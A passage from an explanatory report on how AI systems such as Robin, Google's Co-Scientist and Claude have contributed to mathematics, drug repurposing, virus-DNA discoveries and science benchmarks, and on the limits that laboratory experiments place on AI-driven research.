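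The proofs are weaker evidence against the broader theories behind the doubts, because Collins had already exempted subjects with fixed rules and Zahavy had already granted that models can do deduction. Both can accept all these proofs and still deny that a model could find the right assumptions for a new science.

### Who chose the problems

People chose all the famous problems. OpenAI compiled the list of 4,000, an Anthropic employee suggested trying the Riemann hypothesis in August, and Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi distinguished finding a problem from solving it, and by their standard the models did only the solving, though they did it very well.

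The models do, however, now make many of the choices about how to solve a problem. When Anthropic set Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in August, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Over eleven days, a team of Claude agents decided which intermediate theorems they needed, stated them, checked one another's statements and proved them. In the zeta function work, one Claude set the task and another changed the plan. Mathematicians make similar choices when they look for a useful lemma. The models have not yet posed a question that mathematicians care about for its own sake.

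The models also didn't have to learn anything new about the physical world, even for a problem that came from physics. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the fluid breaks down only in equations that treat it as perfectly continuous. Real water consists of molecules, so the equations stop being accurate before anything in them becomes infinite. Somebody would have to measure the water to learn what it does at that point.

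## What language models have found in the empirical sciences

Most questions in biology, chemistry and medicine also need a measurement. Lean can confirm a language model's proof on a computer, but to confirm that a drug works, somebody has to give it to cells, animals or patients and observe what happens. Language models can still do much of the work before and after the measurement, as two systems from 2025 show.

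### Robin and the retina

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to find new uses for existing drugs by connecting published facts. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, give an example of how slowly people make such connections. By 2010 researchers knew how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on cells. They took another ten years to discover, by screening large numbers of drugs, that the same action can protect hearing.

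Ghareeb and colleagues gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is the main cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. The work then went like this:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals two at a time. The winner was to help a layer of cells behind the retina to swallow more waste.
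2. Robin reviewed about 400 papers on this idea and proposed 30 drugs, which a language model ranked.
3. People tested the top five candidates on human retinal cells and uploaded the measurements.
4. Robin analysed the data and suggested finding out which genes one of the drugs, Y-27632, switches on. People ran that experiment too. Robin's analysis showed three times the normal activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
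5. Robin proposed more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632 and already has approval in Japan for treating glaucoma.

Robin calculated that cells treated with ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells. A human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75 times. Both found an improvement, but their estimates of its size differ fourfold, which is a serious disagreement. Ghareeb and colleagues mention one difference in method, that the human also removed some background signal, but that signal was minimal and can hardly explain the gap.

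It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632. The researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so ripasudil's stronger effect may come from the higher dose. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need other doses. Robin had suggested testing the cells by feeding them fragments of light-sensing cells, which they swallow in the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent particles because those were available.

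The idea came from combining existing knowledge. Robin's literature search had found a single paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal cells swallow more, and ripasudil was a fairly natural next step. But according to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before.

Robin could choose the order of its steps, but it almost always chose the same order, so its developers replaced that choice with a fixed script.

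### Co-Scientist and a leukaemia drug

Google's Co-Scientist puts more effort into the hypothesis and leaves the laboratory results to people. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a team of agents built on Gemini 2.0. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The hypotheses then compete in pairs, gaining or losing rating points as chess players do, and another agent tries to improve the highest-rated ones.

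In one project, Co-Scientist had to find drugs that nobody had tested against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three candidates from its ranking. One was KIRA6, which blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. Researchers had already studied IRE1α in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated its idea as moderately novel.

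People then tested KIRA6 on four types of leukaemia cell and on a non-leukaemia type for comparison. The table shows the concentration that reduced growth by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times lower |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times lower |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 4.8 times higher |
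| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 9.7 times higher |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | – |

A cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. KIRA6 clearly did this in one of the four types of leukaemia cell. In two others, a dose high enough to halve the growth of the leukaemia cells would have harmed the control cells more. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. That fits these results, but they would need to test the idea on more types of cell.

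The other two candidates had little or no effect on MOLM-13 cells. In an earlier round, experts had picked five approved drugs from Co-Scientist's top thirty. Three of them worked, and some of those three already had evidence supporting them. To judge whether four successes out of eight is a good result, we would need to know how often drugs succeed when oncologists choose them without Co-Scientist.

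This table shows who did what in the two projects.

| Step | Robin (ripasudil) | Co-Scientist (KIRA6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the disease | People | People |
| Reading the literature | AI | AI |
| Proposing and ranking drugs | AI | AI |
| Choosing which drugs to test | People, from the AI's ranking | People, from the AI's ranking |
| Running the experiment | People and instruments | People and instruments |
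| Analysing the results | AI, with prompts from experts; a person checked | People |
| Revising the hypothesis | AI, after the first experiment | AI, but only before the experiment |

Another project tested Co-Scientist's hypotheses against an unpublished result. A research group had discovered how some pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between very different species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells and attach tails from various viruses, which lets them enter various hosts. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first. The same group had already reported in 2023 that the shells use tails taken from viruses, which makes the result a little less surprising. Co-Scientist added the idea that using many kinds of tail explains the wide range of hosts.

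### Repeats in the DNA of viruses

Robin and Co-Scientist drew mostly on papers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had made a finding in raw data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the finding as the work of AI agents "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

CRISPR is an immune system in bacteria. It stores pieces of viral DNA between short repeated sequences and uses RNA copies of those pieces to guide a cutting enzyme to matching viruses. Biologists turned it into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. 张 reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and used around 210 million tokens. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20.

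A Claude agent was reading the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria when it noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats, which nobody had told it to look for. It counted them, compared them with known families, searched the literature and passed the case to people as a possible new system. The system includes the enzyme, the repeats and a partner gene whose role is unclear. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that ordinary search programs can only find features that somebody has specified in advance.

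Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the virus copies the repeats into a set of separate short RNAs while it infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This suggests that the repeats do something, but in early October nobody knew what. Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that it is therefore unclear whether the system will be useful.

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports one biologist's argument that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The history of CRISPR supports this. Japanese researchers came across its repeats in 1987, but biologists did not show that CRISPR was an immune system until 2007, and the gene-editing tool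 followed in 2012. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called Claude's result an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology, according to 张.

In Deutsch's terms, Claude found a problem but not an explanation. This is still some evidence that AI can find problems. People chose the family of enzymes and asked for something new, much as Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi chose the objects for the still life, but Claude picked out the anomaly.

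### The Copenhagen team's claim

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that the team there had already found the same pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had been studying these enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the team had also been discussing its unpublished work with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations.

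Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. In the CNN report *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quotes Mestre as calling the two results "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

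Even if the Copenhagen team found the repeats first, Anthropic's result would still be good evidence of Claude's ability, as long as Claude found them independently. Mestre's suspicion about human guidance matters more, because a prompt that named a promising group of viruses, for instance, would have narrowed Claude's search. Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA. However, they all work for Anthropic, so it would help if outside biologists could examine the full prompts and transcripts.

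As Collins would expect, a model could not have learned about the Copenhagen team's work from published papers. But if Anthropic's account is right, Claude didn't need that information, because the same pattern was in a database.

### Symbols that nobody wrote

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so a language model can process it as tokens. But it is not human language, because nobody wrote it to communicate and a sequencing machine produced the record by measuring molecules. Rothschild argues that language models work so well because people have already picked out the facts that matter, but that explanation does not apply to DNA sequences.

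A text-only system can learn about the world from more than people's descriptions of it. Instruments record a great deal of nature as symbols, including genomes, chemical structures and tables of measurements. A system can find something in these records that no person has noticed.

Some systems learn from such records without any human language. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo, a model trained on millions of genomes from bacteria, other simple organisms and the viruses that infect them. Evo has designed new CRISPR systems, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of them work. Other models do something similar with chemical formulas or gene activity in single cells.

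AlphaFold is further from language. It learned from protein structures measured in laboratories over several decades, and it predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, works with weather data. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

These successes show that a system can contribute a great deal to science without understanding a sentence. But the specialised systems do much narrower jobs, so their success doesn't show that language is a poor basis for science. AlphaFold can't suggest which existing drug might help with an eye disease, or explain why a forecast went wrong. The two kinds of system also work well together. Co-Scientist can use specialised models as tools, just as it uses a search engine, and a text-only system could do the same as long as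 the results came back as text or numbers.

### Tests of scientific discovery

Individual discoveries are a biased sample, since companies rarely announce searches that found nothing. Benchmarks give a more balanced picture. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, asked scientists to break real research projects into 43 typical tasks, such as choosing a way to deliver a gene-editing tool into cells. They wrote or collected 1,125 questions about these tasks. The table shows the best score in each field among ten models, the newest released in 2025.

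| Field | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 71% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 60% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Materials science | 486 | 75% | GPT-5 |
| Physics | 163 | 60% | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of difficult science questions that are not tied to any project. Its scores on the new benchmark also varied widely by task. It correctly answered 85% of questions about how to make a molecule from simpler ones, but only 23% of questions about working out a molecule's structure from a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which records how the molecule's atoms respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field.

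The leading models often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so taking a vote among them would not help much. Song and colleagues selected 86 questions that top models usually got wrong. Nearly every model scored below 12% on these, but that selection makes the models look weaker than they are.

They also ran eight projects in which a model proposed an answer, received a result and tried again. In one, the models looked for the metal compound whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. Three of the models found the best of 1.37 million compounds within 100 suggestions. A hundred random picks would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it. The same models were poor at answering direct questions about the properties of such compounds, but they could use the results to look for more compounds like the ones that had done well.

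The opposite happened with planning how to make a molecule. Models that did well on questions about single steps often produced invalid multi-step plans. Errors accumulate in such plans, so if each step has an 85% chance of being right, a five-step plan has only a 44% chance (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). In a third project, which resembled BACON's work, models did better than a standard program at finding the equations behind a set of data.

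Song and colleagues conclude that all the models were still far from a general scientific "superintelligence", but their results are a year old and models have improved quickly since. The projects' results also came from simulations and other calculations, which are fast and give clean answers, so none of the models had to deal with laboratory problems such as a contaminated sample.

Tests from 2026 use real data but usually begin after somebody has collected it. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* presents one such test, in which models analyse biological data. *Anthropic's Claude Surpasses PhD Experts in Bioinformatics with BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports that Claude matched PhD specialists on 76 tasks and did better than panels of scientists on 23 harder ones. On CompBioBench, a similar test from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, Claude Opus 4.6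 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions.

Real projects can test more of the research cycle. Anthropic had two of its models design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms made and tested the proteins. Some of the best designs bound their targets several times more tightly than the best previously published result. These outside measurements are better evidence than a benchmark score because the models could not have found the results in their training data.

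### What a text-only system could get from a laboratory

The examples so far point to three limits on what language models can do in the empirical sciences. They cannot use data that nobody has collected, they sometimes judge data poorly, and physical experiments are slow.

A text-only system could overcome most of the first limit by directing people or robots. Robin did this when it asked for measurements of gene activity and people supplied them. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 system in which a language model planned chemical experiments and ran them on automated equipment. It could cope with unexpected situations better than a planner with fixed instructions. Many instruments already produce numbers, and the machine that measured the retinal cells gave a few for each cell. Robin's analysis agent drew these as scatter plots to decide which cells to count, but a text-only system could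 have worked from the numbers directly. A microscope image is harder to handle because a person or another system has to describe it, and the description may leave out an important detail.

Access to a laboratory would also help with gaps in the literature. Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist reads only freely available papers and has access to few negative results. If ten laboratories try a drug and only the one that gets a good result publishes, the literature makes the drug look effective. A system that could order its own experiment would not have to rely on that one paper.

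Weak judgement is harder to fix in this way. A system can request that an experiment be repeated, or that two drugs be tested at the same dose, but only if it detects a possible problem. Robin can analyse the same data ten times and look for agreement, which reduces random errors but not a mistake that most of the analyses share. Given the same pair of hypotheses again, Robin's ranking model made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for human experts, but this consistency doesn't mean its choices were better.

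Some of this weakness comes from missing knowledge that people could put into words. When Claude first tried to diagnose rare diseases, its approach was quite different from a doctor's. Anthropic reports that the researchers interviewed an expert, wrote down the expert's steps and taught them to Claude, which then did well. So a text-only system can improve its judgement by learning how experts work, at least when they can explain it. Collins would expect this to work best in molecular biology and other "hypernormal" fields, where specialists already agree on how to judge results.

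An AI that directs experiments cannot make cells grow faster. In the Robin experiments, the retinal cells had to fill the bottom of their dish and then mature for another seven days before anyone could test a drug on them. The test itself took about four hours. A round of testing therefore takes more than a week, even if the AI's part takes only minutes. Trials in patients take much longer. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes an AI system that combined text mining with other data to pick out the protein TNIK as a target for treatment. That project has reached the second of the three phases of trials that a drug normally goes through.

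Suppose a project takes 20 weeks of reading and planning and 30 weeks of experiments. An AI that did all the reading and planning instantly would cut the total from 50 weeks to 30. If it also chose experiments so well that half of them became unnecessary, the project would take 15 weeks. Robots could shorten it further by running many experiments at once, but only when the experiments do not depend on each other's results.
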